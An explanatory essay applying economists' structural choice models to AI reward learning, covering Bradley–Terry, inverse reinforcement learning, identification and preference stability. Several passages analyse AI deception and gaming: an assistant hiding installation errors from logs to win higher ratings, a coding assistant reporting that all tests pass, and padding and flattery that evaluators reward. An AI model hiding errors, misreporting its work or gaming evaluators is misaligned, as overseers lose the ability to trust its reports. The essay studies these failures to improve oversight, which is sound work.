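The Bradley–Terry formula has the form of a structural choice model. Daniel McFadden developed these models in the 1970s. They are called random-utility models because part of each option's utility is random. Economists usually build the rest of the utility from the option's features, which lets them predict choices nobody has faced yet.

Suppose commuters lose 0.05 points of utility for each minute of travel and 0.4 for each pound of fare. A 40-minute bus journey costing £2 then has a utility of −2.8, and a 25-minute car journey costing £6 has a utility of −3.65. The formula predicts that 70% will take the bus. If the city opens a railway offering a 20-minute journey for £4, the train's utility is −2.6, and the same formula with three options predicts that 46% will take the train, 38% the bus and 16% the car. This forecast needs no data on trains,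 but it assumes that a minute on a train is as unpleasant as a minute on a bus.

An analyst could fit the original choices equally well by giving the bus a score 0.85 points above the car's, but those scores couldn't be used to score the train. Unlike those scores, a neural reward model can be applied to a new option, such as a new text, but it uses whatever features predicted past choices, whether or not people care about them. Developers judge the model by its predictions, so nothing in the procedure favours features that people value over features that usually accompany them.

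Rawat and Rust compare reduced-form work to imitation learning, and structural estimation to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. One of their examples is Denmark's tax on new cars, which had always been high, so the data had little variation for estimating a reduced-form model. Kenneth Gillingham and others estimated drivers' preferences under the high tax and used them to simulate lower taxes. Their model predicted that a lower car tax combined with a higher fuel tax would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

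The largest published use of inverse reinforcement learning that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Researchers there inferred preferences over routes from 110 million trips, using a model with 360 million parameters, and improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%. This shows that inferred rewards can be useful at scale. But rewarding scenic routes does not change how scenic a road appears in the data, so the researchers could do without a model of how the data would respond to the reward.

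The random part of utility needs an interpretation too. In the economic models that Rawat and Rust survey, it stands for information that the chooser has and the analyst lacks. An evaluator who rejects a good recipe because they are vegetarian is expressing a preference that the analyst can't see, while one who approves a broken program because they are tired has made a mistake. Bradley–Terry treats both as noise, but only mistakes should become rarer if developers give evaluators more time.

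### Separating what people value from what comes with it

Causal reward models learn from edited answers, which are meant to isolate the features that people value. Developers change only an answer's formatting or tone and train the reward model to score both versions alike. They also introduce a factual error into an answer and train the model to score the altered version lower. The stronger checker for train rules used a similar idea.

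This assumes that the first kind of edit changes nothing people care about. That is plausible for an opening phrase like "Certainly!", but headings can make a long answer easier to use. The method also covers only features that someone thought to edit. And it can't help when the text doesn't contain the relevant fact, as with the coding assistant's message that all tests pass.

### What evaluators see and believe

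*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models evaluators who see only part of what an AI system did. The evaluator forms a belief about what happened, calculates the expected value under that belief, and chooses between outputs according to a formula like Bradley–Terry.

In one of their examples, an assistant installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The assistant can hide error messages from the log. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful installation is worth 6, a visible error −4, a hidden error −5 and skipping the installation 0, and that half of all attempts succeed. An honest attempt is then worth 1 on average, and one that hides any errors is worth 0.5.

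An evaluator who sees an empty log doesn't know whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid an error. If they think there is a 10% chance of a hidden error, they score the empty log −0.5. Hiding errors then earns 2.75 on average (half of 6 plus half of −0.5), while honesty still earns 1. Hiding errors earns less than honesty only if the evaluator thinks there is more than an 80% chance that an empty log means a hidden error.

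A developer who knows what the evaluator believes can correct for it. If skipping is worth 0 and the evaluator gives an empty log −0.5 because they believe there is a 10% chance of a hidden error, then a hidden error must be worth −5. The developer can then penalise hidden errors directly, if the training system can detect them.

Too much suspicion is also harmful. In another example, a successful installation leaves no message, and evaluators who assume the worst lead the assistant to produce long logs they would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that when what happened fully determines the log, these are the only two ways to fail. Any policy that is best by the evaluators' judgement but not in fact must either lead them to overrate it more than they would overrate the best policy, or sacrifice value to avoid being underrated.

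Lang and colleagues tested the correction on four versions of these examples, using a simulated evaluator whose beliefs and choice probabilities the learning system knew exactly. The ordinary method failed in all four, while the corrected method, which accounted for the evaluator's beliefs, found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those three to luck, because the choices did not fully determine the values. So the correction can work when someone supplies the right beliefs. They also prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values, as long as exact beliefs would have determined the values.

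Their model holds the evaluator's belief fixed whatever the policy does. If evaluators discover that the assistant hides errors, the 10% changes and the correction is out of date. An evaluator who knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly even without reading any logs. Real evaluators are between these two extremes, so a structural model needs to describe how their beliefs change as they learn about the policy.

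Evaluators don't form beliefs about every step an AI system might have taken. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes an output by a list of features. The output's true value is the sum of each feature's worth multiplied by the degree to which it is present. The evaluator's judgement is the same sum, but uses the degree to which they believe each feature is present.

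For example, suppose an evaluator thinks a polished program is 80% likely to be correct and rates it 5.8, and thinks an unpolished program is 50% likely to be correct and rates it 3. If only correctness and polish matter, the second rating implies that correctness is worth 6, and the first then implies that polish is worth 1 (5.8 minus 4.8). If the polished program is broken, its true value is 1, but an ordinary reward model would learn to give it 5.8.

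This calculation still needs someone or something to detect that the program is broken. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal representations of a large pretrained model, which may include features that evaluators miss. The developer would not have to know the evaluators' features, as long as a linear translation from the model's features to theirs exists and matches their beliefs. The paper is theoretical, and this proposal still has to be tested by others.

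### From judgement to reported choice

Bradley–Terry also assumes a particular shape for Φ. Suppose evaluators follow the formula 90% of the time and click at random otherwise. If A is 2 points better than B and B is 4 points better than C, the evaluators' choices imply gaps of 1.7 and 2.6 under Bradley–Terry. The direct comparison of A with C implies a gap of 2.9, although the two smaller gaps add up to 4.3. Random clicks make preferences look weaker than they are, and the error grows with the true gap.

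Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, avoids this by leaving Φ unknown and assuming only that a larger gap in reward never makes the better output less likely to win. Econometricians have studied such models since the 1970s, mostly to estimate the parameters of a utility function. Kallus instead looks for the policy with the highest reward within a limit on how far it moves from the reference policy. Multiplying all the gaps between rewards by the same positive number doesn't change this policy, so many details of the choice process don't matter. Proof-of-concept experiments on simulated data and on Qwen3, a family of language models, illustrated that the approach tolerates a wrong assumption about Φ.

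The method assumes that each output has a fixed average reward and that the noise does not depend on which outputs people compare. The second assumption fails if optimisation makes outputs harder to judge, as it did for the students who tested programs. A flexible Φ also doesn't correct for padding. If hurried evaluators consistently overrate padded answers by 1.6, the method will accurately learn that error as part of the average reward.

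### Estimating how hard each feature is to fake

The Kenyan phone experiment is the most complete test of a structural approach. Björkegren and colleagues assume that each person has a natural level of every behaviour, such as how many texts they send, and that moving *a* units away from it takes effort worth (*c*/2)*a*². If a rule pays *b* for each unit, the person moves by *b*/*c*. The researchers choose the rule that will predict best once everyone has responded to it, rather than fitting a rule to natural behaviour.

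To estimate c, they paid participants for one behaviour at a time in randomly chosen weeks, for example 3 shillings for each evening text, and compared what participants did in paid and unpaid weeks. The estimates imply that an average person paid one US cent per action would send about 29 more texts a week but make only about two more calls. The later version of the study, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025), puts the loss from disclosing the robust rules at 9.3%, up from about 8%. This is still well below the 23% for standard rules, but the standard errors are 4.2 and 5.9 percentage points, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

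Asking people how much they would change their behaviour is much cheaper than running an experiment. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) compared the two methods in an online appendix. In the experiment, the hardest of the seven behaviours in the rules they examined was about 100 times as hard to fake as the easiest. The survey answers implied a ratio of only 1.5, but even these poor estimates were useful for predicting income. The table gives the typical error in dollars that the estimated model predicts for each rule.

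| Rule for predicting income | Error if secret | Error if disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.57 | 3.88 |
| Robust, with costs from the survey | 3.58 | 3.64 |
| Robust, with costs from the experiment | 3.58 | 3.59 |

For predicting intelligence, all six errors were between 4.97 and 4.99, so there was almost nothing to gain.

Wrong costs can do much more damage. In a simulation from the 2020 version, the standard rule's mean squared error rose from 0.27 to about 3,961 once people gamed it. A robust rule with the right costs had an error of 1.9. Doubling the costs and ignoring how behaviours affect each other raised that error to 10.8, slightly worse than guessing the average for everyone. Refitting this misspecified rule twice on the resulting behaviour reduced its error to 2.5. The standard rule's error was still 8.4 after two refits, so even a crude structural model was a better starting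 point.

*Microfoundation Inference for Strategic Prediction* (Bracale, Somerstep and colleagues, 2025) estimates the costs by comparing people's data before and after someone deploys a rule, without paying anyone to change a particular behaviour. The paper shows that a finite number of deployments can't reveal a completely general cost function, because each shows only one response from each kind of person. It therefore assumes that the costs belong to a broad family that includes the quadratic ones above. Its forecasts, like those of any structural model, depend on this assumption when a new rule pushes people further than the old ones did.

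Hennessy and Goodhart present the general method as a way of answering the Lucas critique in machine learning. For each candidate formula, the statistician calculates how people would manipulate their data in response, measures the formula's error on the manipulated data, and then chooses the formula with the lowest error. The statistician has no reason to count the effort people still waste on gaming, but averaging different formulas reduces it. If one formula puts a weight of 2 on one feature and another puts a weight of 2 on a different feature, their average puts a weight of 1 on each. If the effort needed to change a feature rises with the square of the change, at the same rate for both features, averaging halves the total effort.

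For an AI system, the covariance rule from the previous section can replace these costs, with κ times the covariance used in place of 1/c. Developers can measure the covariance by sampling, which is far easier than paying 1,557 people. But the covariance changed during training, so the response part may need frequent updating even if the other parts stay fixed.

### Padding with the parts separated

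In the padding example, a structural model would represent people as valuing quality q and giving no weight to thoroughness f for its own sake. Suppose hurried evaluators see only f and rate an answer at 0.8 × (f − the average padding they expect), and that training increases average padding by the score's weight on f divided by 0.4. The original weight of 0.8 then produces padding of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, as before.

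The table shows each model's prediction for an answer with f = 2. The structural predictions use the correct amount and spread of padding, which developers would have to measure or calculate from the response part.

| Situation | Ordinary reward model | Structural model: judgement | Structural model: quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| All answers padded by 2, evaluators unaware | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0 |
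| All answers padded by 2, evaluators told | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven padding, evaluators unaware | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Uneven padding, evaluators told how uneven it is | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The structural model is right in every row. It also predicts that halving the weight on f would halve the padding, which the ordinary reward model can't predict. But it fails if users come to like thoroughness for its own sake, since that changes the values part. It would also fail if a new training algorithm made padding four times as easy, because the policy would then pad by 8 when the model predicts 2.

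Refitting and structural modelling also lead to different scores. Suppose half the prompts leave no room for padding and the other half leave twice the average. At a weight of 0.8, the policy pads by 0 on the first half and by 4 on the second. The best straight line for these answers has a slope of 0.19. If developers adopt that slope, the policy nearly stops padding, and the next refit gives 0.68. Further refits give 0.24, 0.62 and 0.28, and very slowly approach 0.42. Hennessy and Goodhart's method, applied to straight lines, gives 0.35 in one step. After the policy has responded, the mean squared error is 0.55 at a slope of 0.35, 0.58 at 0.42 and 2.8 at the original 0.8, with the constant adjusted each time.

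A score that predicts quality well may still be a poor target for training. If every response is padded by the same amount, subtracting a constant from the score corrects its predictions but doesn't change the reward for padding. Björkegren and colleagues could ignore this problem because they wanted to measure people's incomes, and their model leaves out behaviour that changes those incomes. AI developers want training to improve quality, so they also need to know how much real improvement each unit of reward produces.

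Suppose real quality is ten times as hard to increase as padding. A weight of 0.8 on f then raises quality by 0.2 and padding by 2. Suppose developers can also measure h, which equals quality plus unrelated noise with a variance of 1. For example, h could be a rough check of whether an answer's sources support its claims. Among the reference policy's answers, h predicts quality less well than f does, so f would do better in a test on held-out data. But if the policy can't fake h, a weight of 0.8 on h also raises quality by 0.2 and adds no padding.

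## What comparisons and choices can identify about preferences

A structural reward model needs separate estimates of people's values, their beliefs and how they choose, but every verdict from an evaluator reflects all three. Economists say that data identify a quantity if, even with unlimited observations, only one value of that quantity would fit them. Collecting more data of the same kind reduces sampling error but can't fix a failure of identification.

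Suppose that in the wheat market fertiliser always costs 30 and only buyers' income varies. Price and quantity then move along the supply curve, so a statistician can recover the supply equation exactly, but not the demand equation. The true demand equation is Q = 80 − 2P + Y, but Q = 135 − 5P + 1.5Y implies the same price and quantity at every income, so no amount of such data could distinguish them. Both equations correctly predict the effect of a rise in income, but their predictions differ for the 12.5% wheat tax, which reduces the quantity to 66 according to the true equation and to 63.5 according to the other. If fertiliser costs varied too, price and quantity would sometimes move along the demand curve, and the statistician could recover its slope.

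### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons leave a constant undetermined for each prompt, which is harmless, but missing comparisons cause a more serious problem. Suppose evaluators have compared short answers with short ones and long answers with long ones, but never a short answer with a long one. Adding 3 points to the reward of every long answer would not change the probability of any observed choice, yet with β = 1 it would multiply the odds of a long answer by 20. This is also why refitting did not correct uniform padding. Enough judgements on even one pair containing a short and a long answer would determine the missing constant.

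The scale of the rewards depends on how noisy the evaluators are. If they choose A over B 73% of the time, the gap in reward could be one point with the standard amount of noise or two points with twice as much. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) follows the usual practice of setting the noise to 1. This is acceptable for developers who choose β by testing, since adjusting β compensates for an error in the scale.

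The assumed shape of the noise also affects the relative sizes of the gaps. Suppose B beats A 73% of the time and C beats B 88% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, but if evaluators' errors are normally distributed, it is about 1.9 times as large. Bradley–Terry predicts that C will beat A 95.3% of the time, and normal errors imply 96.4%, so telling the two assumptions apart would take over a thousand verdicts on that pair.

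Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that comparisons with Bradley–Terry noise identify more about the reward than comparisons without errors. If evaluators always picked the better answer, their choices would reveal only a ranking. With noise, how often they disagree also indicates how far apart two answers are in reward. This matters because two rewards with the same ranking can produce quite different policies. The table uses the earlier reference policy, which produces A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, with β = 1.

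| | Rewards of 0, 0.1 and 2 | Rewards of 0, 1.9 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Probability of B | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Probability of C | 0.44 | 0.22 |

As β approaches zero, both policies produce C almost every time. A ranking is therefore enough for extreme optimisation when the system controls exactly what it produces, but not when its actions have uncertain results. Suppose a coding assistant can deliver B for certain or try a method that produces A or C with equal probability. The gamble is worth 1 under both rewards, while B is worth 0.1 under one and 1.9 under the other, so the better choice depends on which reward is correct. Evaluators could settle this by comparing gambles. In a one-step problem, such comparisons determine the rewards up to a shift and a change of scale.

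### Keeping or replacing an engine

Bus engine replacement has been a standard problem in this field since John Rust studied it in 1987. Rawat uses a small version to show what can be learned from preferences. An engine has low or high mileage, and evaluators compare keeping it with replacing it. The table below gives the optimised policy, which is the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem with β = 0.5. The last column shows the reward that direct preference optimisation would recover.

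| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reference policy | Optimised policy | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.03 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.27 | −0.40 |

The recovered reward has the right gap between keeping and replacing, 1.5 at low mileage and 0.7 at high mileage, so it predicts every comparison correctly. But its values for both actions are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage. As a result, it ranks keeping a low-mileage engine slightly below keeping a high-mileage one, when the true reward is 0.8 higher.

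Rawat treats each decision as separate, so these errors do no harm. They matter if today's decision affects tomorrow's mileage. Suppose a new engine starts the next period at low mileage, and a low-mileage engine that the owner keeps has an even chance of reaching high mileage. Suppose also that rewards in the next period count 90% as much as rewards now. An owner maximising the true reward would replace high-mileage engines, but one maximising the recovered reward would never replace an engine. An ambiguity that is harmless when a chatbot gives single answers can therefore mislead an agent whose actions determine what situation it faces next.

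Skalse and colleagues show that comparing whole sequences of events from the same starting point removes this kind of error. Comparing arbitrary fragments, including single steps from different situations, determines the reward of every step that can occur. Both results assume unlimited data and noise that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Many rewards behind the same behaviour

An analyst can also observe what people do instead of asking them to compare options. Someone who plans ahead chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the value of what it leads to, and their choices reveal only how these totals differ between actions. In the engine example, the owner's behaviour gives the analyst two probabilities, one for each mileage, from which to estimate four rewards.

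In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a whole family of rewards that lead to the same behaviour. Take any number h for each situation, and let γ be the weight on the next period's reward:

new reward = old reward + γ × (expected h next period) − (h now)

The owner in effect receives h on reaching a situation and gives it back on leaving. These amounts cancel out, apart from a fixed amount at the start, so they don't affect which plan is best. With γ = 0.9, setting h to 2 at high mileage and 0 at low mileage gives the reshaped reward below.

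| | True reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at low mileage | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| Replace at low mileage | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Keep at high mileage | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Replace at high mileage | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Best action at high mileage, ordinary routes | Replace | Replace |
| Best action at high mileage, hilly routes | Replace | Keep |

On the hilly routes, a low-mileage engine that the owner keeps has a 90% chance of reaching high mileage, up from 50% on ordinary routes. The two rewards fit the owner's behaviour on ordinary routes equally well but imply opposite choices on hilly ones.

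Rust, and later Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, showed that an analyst can recover the rewards from choices if they also know γ, the chances of moving between situations, the distribution of the noise, and the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. Knowing that a replacement costs 0.5 at either mileage, for example, would rule out the reshaped reward. Rawat and Rust stress that a wrong anchor can make predictions wrong without making the fit any worse. The same error in every situation is harmless because it shifts all the rewards equally. They describe a fairly natural anchor from a study of serialised fiction, which assumes that readers who stop get a reward of zero from then on.

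Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, explain that economists need an exact reward to predict responses to new conditions, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning usually accept any reward that fits. Ng and Russell's original method (2000) chose the reward under which the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by the widest margin. This picks a single reward, but the data do not establish that it is the right one. Even setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability fits any behaviour perfectly, but it does not explain why people behave that way.

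Observing people in different conditions gives better evidence of their preferences. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), prove that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if the consequences of actions differ enough between them. Data on when the owner replaces engines on hilly routes as well would rule out the reshaped reward. If the environments are too similar, though, small errors in the data can cause large errors in the estimated reward.

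Behaviour in a single environment is sometimes enough to determine differences in reward. Kuno Kim and colleagues studied environments where the result of every action is certain, and found that whether behaviour is enough depends on which moves are possible. If every way back to a situation takes an even number of steps, for example, behaviour leaves some of these differences undetermined.

Behaviour also doesn't reveal how an action's reward depends on its outcome. Suppose a repair works half the time. An owner who values success and failure at 1 each behaves exactly like one who values success at 11 and failure at −9, because the repair is worth 1 on average to both. If the success rate rises to 90%, the repair is worth 1 to the first owner and 9 to the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards can depend on outcomes, a reward function that fits behaviour in one environment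 may give almost arbitrary values to actions whose odds change in a new one.

### Separating values from mistakes

The results so far assume that people choose well apart from random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward and a planning process, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. Any reward can explain any behaviour if the planning process is chosen to suit it. The same behaviour could come from someone who cares about nothing, a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what they do, or a perfectly irrational person who wants to do the opposite.

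Scientists usually deal with such possibilities by preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. All three strange explanations are about as short as possible, because each needs only a program for the behaviour and a few extra instructions. A believable explanation also has to specify how strong every bias is and why, for example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If we reverse both the reward and the planning process in the believable explanation, we get one of similar length in which the person wants the opposite.

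This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorems about comparisons. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They also give only informal reasons why believable explanations would be longer. But even if the believable explanation were as short as the others, favouring simplicity would not select it.

Nobody would seriously adopt the strange explanations, but a milder version of the problem affects reward models. An evaluator who approves a polished program with a bug may value polish or may have missed the bug. Ordinary reward models are trained as if people want whatever they approve, which is also the simpler explanation.

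One reply is to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake. People constantly judge each other's aims and errors, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and call these normative assumptions. For example, developers could assume that evaluators' verdicts are closer to the evaluators' values after more testing. Verdicts alone can't prove this, but few people would object to it.

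The argument holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more varied environments are not enough by themselves. They can help once the analyst has limited which mistakes the person might make. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, inferred people's preferences together with particular biases such as short-sighted planning.

Data other than choices might help too. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one unlikely pair of cards would beat her hand. Bob has been playing very confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the winning pair. Someone who could follow her reasoning could tell whether she was relying on the odds or on Bob's confidence, but they would need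 to know what each step represented. For evaluators, the nearest equivalents are probably their stated reasons and records of what they checked.

### Questions that every fitting reward answers alike

Some questions about a reward can be answered even when the reward itself can't be identified. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) studies which predictions are the same under every reward that fits the data. In the engine example, suppose a city pays owners 0.3 for each replacement. Adding 0.3 to the reward for replacing has the same effect on behaviour whether we start from the true reward or the reshaped one, so the data identify how owners would respond to the payment.

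The two rewards lead to different predictions when the cost of replacement doubles. Under the true reward, the cost rises from 0.5 to 1, and the owner still replaces high-mileage engines. Under the reshaped reward, the cost at high mileage rises from 2.5 to 5, and the owner stops replacing them. Kalouptsidi and colleagues give conditions for telling the two kinds of question apart, and they found examples of both in a model of agricultural land use.

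Comparisons between policies can also be reliable. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the logarithm of each action's probability correctly measures how much better one policy is than another if the environment stays the same, even though it is useless as an account of what people want. This result still assumes that people plan well apart from noise.

In principle, comparisons can determine what hard optimisation does to a chatbot's single answers. If Bradley–Terry holds and evaluators compare unlimited pairs from the reference policy, every reward that fits gives the same optimised policy at a given β. This is because the exact solution depends only on differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and it never produces an answer that the reference policy could not.

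With limited data, this is true only of mild optimisation. A set of 100,000 comparisons contains at most 200,000 answers, so it will probably have few or no examples of any kind of answer rarer than one in 200,000. A policy could produce only such answers with a KL divergence of about 12 nats. Their scores would depend on how the reward model extrapolates, and another model that fits the comparisons equally well could score them very differently.

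Even unlimited comparisons don't settle whether hard optimisation makes the answers better. In the padding example, hurried evaluators give each answer 0.8f. They may value thoroughness for its own sake, or value quality and treat thoroughness as a sign of it. As long as their beliefs stay the same, both explanations predict the same verdicts and therefore the same optimised policy. If that policy pads every answer by 2, its answers are 1.6 points better under the first explanation and no better under the second. Developers could find out which is right, without a full account of evaluators' preferences, by asking people to check a sample of padded answers carefully and seeing whether the ratings fall.

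### When the model of choice is slightly wrong

Skalse and colleagues note that their results assume the learning method models people's choices correctly, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate later concluded that very mild errors in the assumed model of behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

The damage an error does depends on the case. Suppose the engine owner's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula applied to long-run values, and an analyst knows that replacement costs 0.5. The table shows the rewards the analyst would infer from unlimited data.

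| Assumed weight on the next period | Keep at low mileage | Keep at high mileage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.53 | −0.73 |

Assuming a weight of 0.8 makes little difference. But an analyst who assumes the owner doesn't look ahead at all concludes that the owner would rather replace a high-mileage engine than keep it, even with no future benefit. All three rows fit the owner's choices perfectly, so the analyst couldn't detect the mistake from the fit.

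Optimisation can greatly magnify a small error. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one flatters the evaluators and they choose it 55% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, this implies a reward gap of 0.2. If 1% of the reference policy's answers are flattering and all other answers score the same, the share of flattering answers after optimisation is 1.5% at β = 0.5, 36% at β = 0.05 and over 99% at β = 0.02. Neither more comparisons nor a more flexible model of the noise would help, because the evaluators do choose flattery slightly more often.

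## Whether human preferences are stable enough to serve as fixed parameters

Even if developers could identify people's preferences exactly, a structural reward model would need those preferences to stay the same when the policy changes. Economists call a quantity they expect to stay fixed under such changes a deep parameter, and their usual example is taste. Whether tastes are deep parameters depends partly on evidence and partly on what we count as a taste.

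### The case for fixed tastes

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, gave an unusually bold defence of the view that preferences are stable. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in prices or incomes, broadly understood, before concluding that tastes have changed.

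Stigler and Becker argue that households combine goods with time, knowledge and skill to produce the things they really want. For example, people who listen to a lot of good music often come to want more of it, which looks like a change in taste. On Stigler and Becker's account, the listener wants music appreciation, and practice makes her better at producing it. If an hour of listening gives a novice 2 units of appreciation and an experienced listener 4, each unit takes the experienced listener half as much time, so she consumes more of it even though how much she values it relative to other things hasn't changed.

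They explained advertising in a similar way. An advert changes what people believe a product will do for them, whether or not the belief is true. Suppose a cream costs £10, and an advert convinces a buyer that it works 25% better than she thought. In her mind, the price of the result she wants has fallen from £10 to £8, so she may buy more even though her tastes haven't changed. On this account, users who start to like padded answers may just have come to believe, perhaps wrongly, that padding is a sign of something they already wanted.

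This keeps tastes fixed by attributing the change to skills and beliefs, which only partly helps developers. A reward model that scores a text without knowing the reader's skills and beliefs will still go out of date when they change. But the distinction between tastes and beliefs affects the remedy. If users like padding because of a false belief, telling them the truth should lower their ratings of padded text, and developers have a good reason not to train on the mistaken ratings.

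Stigler and Becker accepted that they could not prove their hypothesis directly, and asked readers to judge it by its usefulness. This leads to the weaker claim that assuming stable tastes constrains the explanations economists can give. Changing tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", because an economist can explain any behaviour after the fact by saying that people wanted something new. Meier and Sprenger, in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences*, repeat this point and add that researchers who let preferences vary must measure them again in every period.

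The weaker claim is good advice for developers whose ratings have drifted. Before concluding that people want something different, they should check whether evaluators are tired, the instructions have changed, or the outputs are misleading evaluators in a new way. But the claim doesn't establish that tastes are fixed, and developers can use an unmeasured skill to explain away the drift as easily as an unmeasured taste.

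### When the answer depends on the question

Psychologists found a more basic problem: people's preferences can depend on how someone asks about them. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average winnings. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the riskier bet a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The students chose a bet from each pair. About an hour later, they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet if they owned it.

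| | Higher price for the safer bet | Higher price for the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the riskier bet | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but priced it higher only 12% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 reversed their preference in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

Random mistakes can't explain this pattern. Lichtenstein and Slovic considered a model in which the safer bet is truly preferred with probability p, and people sometimes report the opposite by accident, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Under this model, the four figures in the table imply that p(1 − p) is about 0.295, which is impossible because p(1 − p) can't exceed 0.25. Bradley–Terry also treats inconsistency as random error around a fixed preference, so it would fit these data badly if an analyst used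 it for both tasks.

The likely explanation is that people who have to name a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In a second experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible losses strongly affected choices but not prices, and the size of the prizes affected only prices. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, the same researchers found reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, including for bets that lose money on average.

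Such results support the view that people often construct a preference when asked for one, instead of reporting a value they already had. Evaluators generally compare two answers side by side, but a chatbot's user usually sees only one. If the effect carries over from bets to text, a reward model could predict side-by-side choices perfectly and still misjudge how much users value each answer on its own.

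Preferences may also depend on the institutions people live under, which is the subject of *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998). Some of the experiments reviewed in *Stability of Experimental and Survey Measures of Risk, Time, and Social Preferences* (Chuang and Schechter, 2015) fit this idea. Doing better at school made Kenyan girls more generous, and Nepali women randomly chosen to be offered a savings account became more patient and more willing to take risks. But a vocational training programme in Indian slums had no effect on attitudes to risk. Some studies find that natural disasters make survivors avoid risk more, while others find the opposite.

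### Testing the same people again

A more direct approach is to measure people's preferences and then measure them again later. Chuang and Schechter collected studies that did this at intervals from a few days to six years. A correlation of 1 between the two measurements would mean people kept exactly the same positions relative to one another, and 0 would mean the first measurement didn't help predict the second.

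| Preference | Correlations in all studies | Correlations with at least 100 people |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | −0.38 to 0.68 | 0.13 to 0.55 |
| Waiting for a larger reward | 0.004 to 0.75 | 0.09 to 0.68 |
| Trust, generosity and cooperation | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.12 to 0.28 (one study) |

These figures may be too high, since researchers who find no correlation are less likely to publish. In Chuang and Schechter's own data, collected in rural Paraguay between 2002 and 2010, answers to survey questions about trust were fairly stable, but choices in risk experiments were almost uncorrelated over time. Thefts and changes in income did not explain the instability. Confusion probably explains some of it, since 27% of people in 2009 preferred a guaranteed 50,000 guaraníes to an even chance of 50,000 or 100,000.

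Meier and Sprenger got a more encouraging result at a free tax-advice centre in Boston. They asked low-income clients to choose between $50 later and a smaller sum sooner, and paid some of them according to their choices. Among the 203 people who gave usable answers in two consecutive years, the correlation between the two years' answers was about 0.5. The pattern of choices across all participants hardly changed.

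The largest study of this kind, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combined data on 579,114 people but covered only attitudes to risk. It estimated a reliability of 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own attitudes and 0.25 for experimental tasks. Reliability is the share of the variation between people that isn't random error, so with a reliability of 0.25, even a perfectly fixed preference would produce a retest correlation of only 0.25.

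Low correlations are therefore weak evidence that tastes change. Averaging more measurements would help, since nine independent tasks, each with a reliability of 0.25, would have a combined reliability of 0.75. The study also found that different measures of risk preference had an average correlation of only 0.17, and averaging would not help with that. Unreliable measurement explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, so many of them may be measuring different things.

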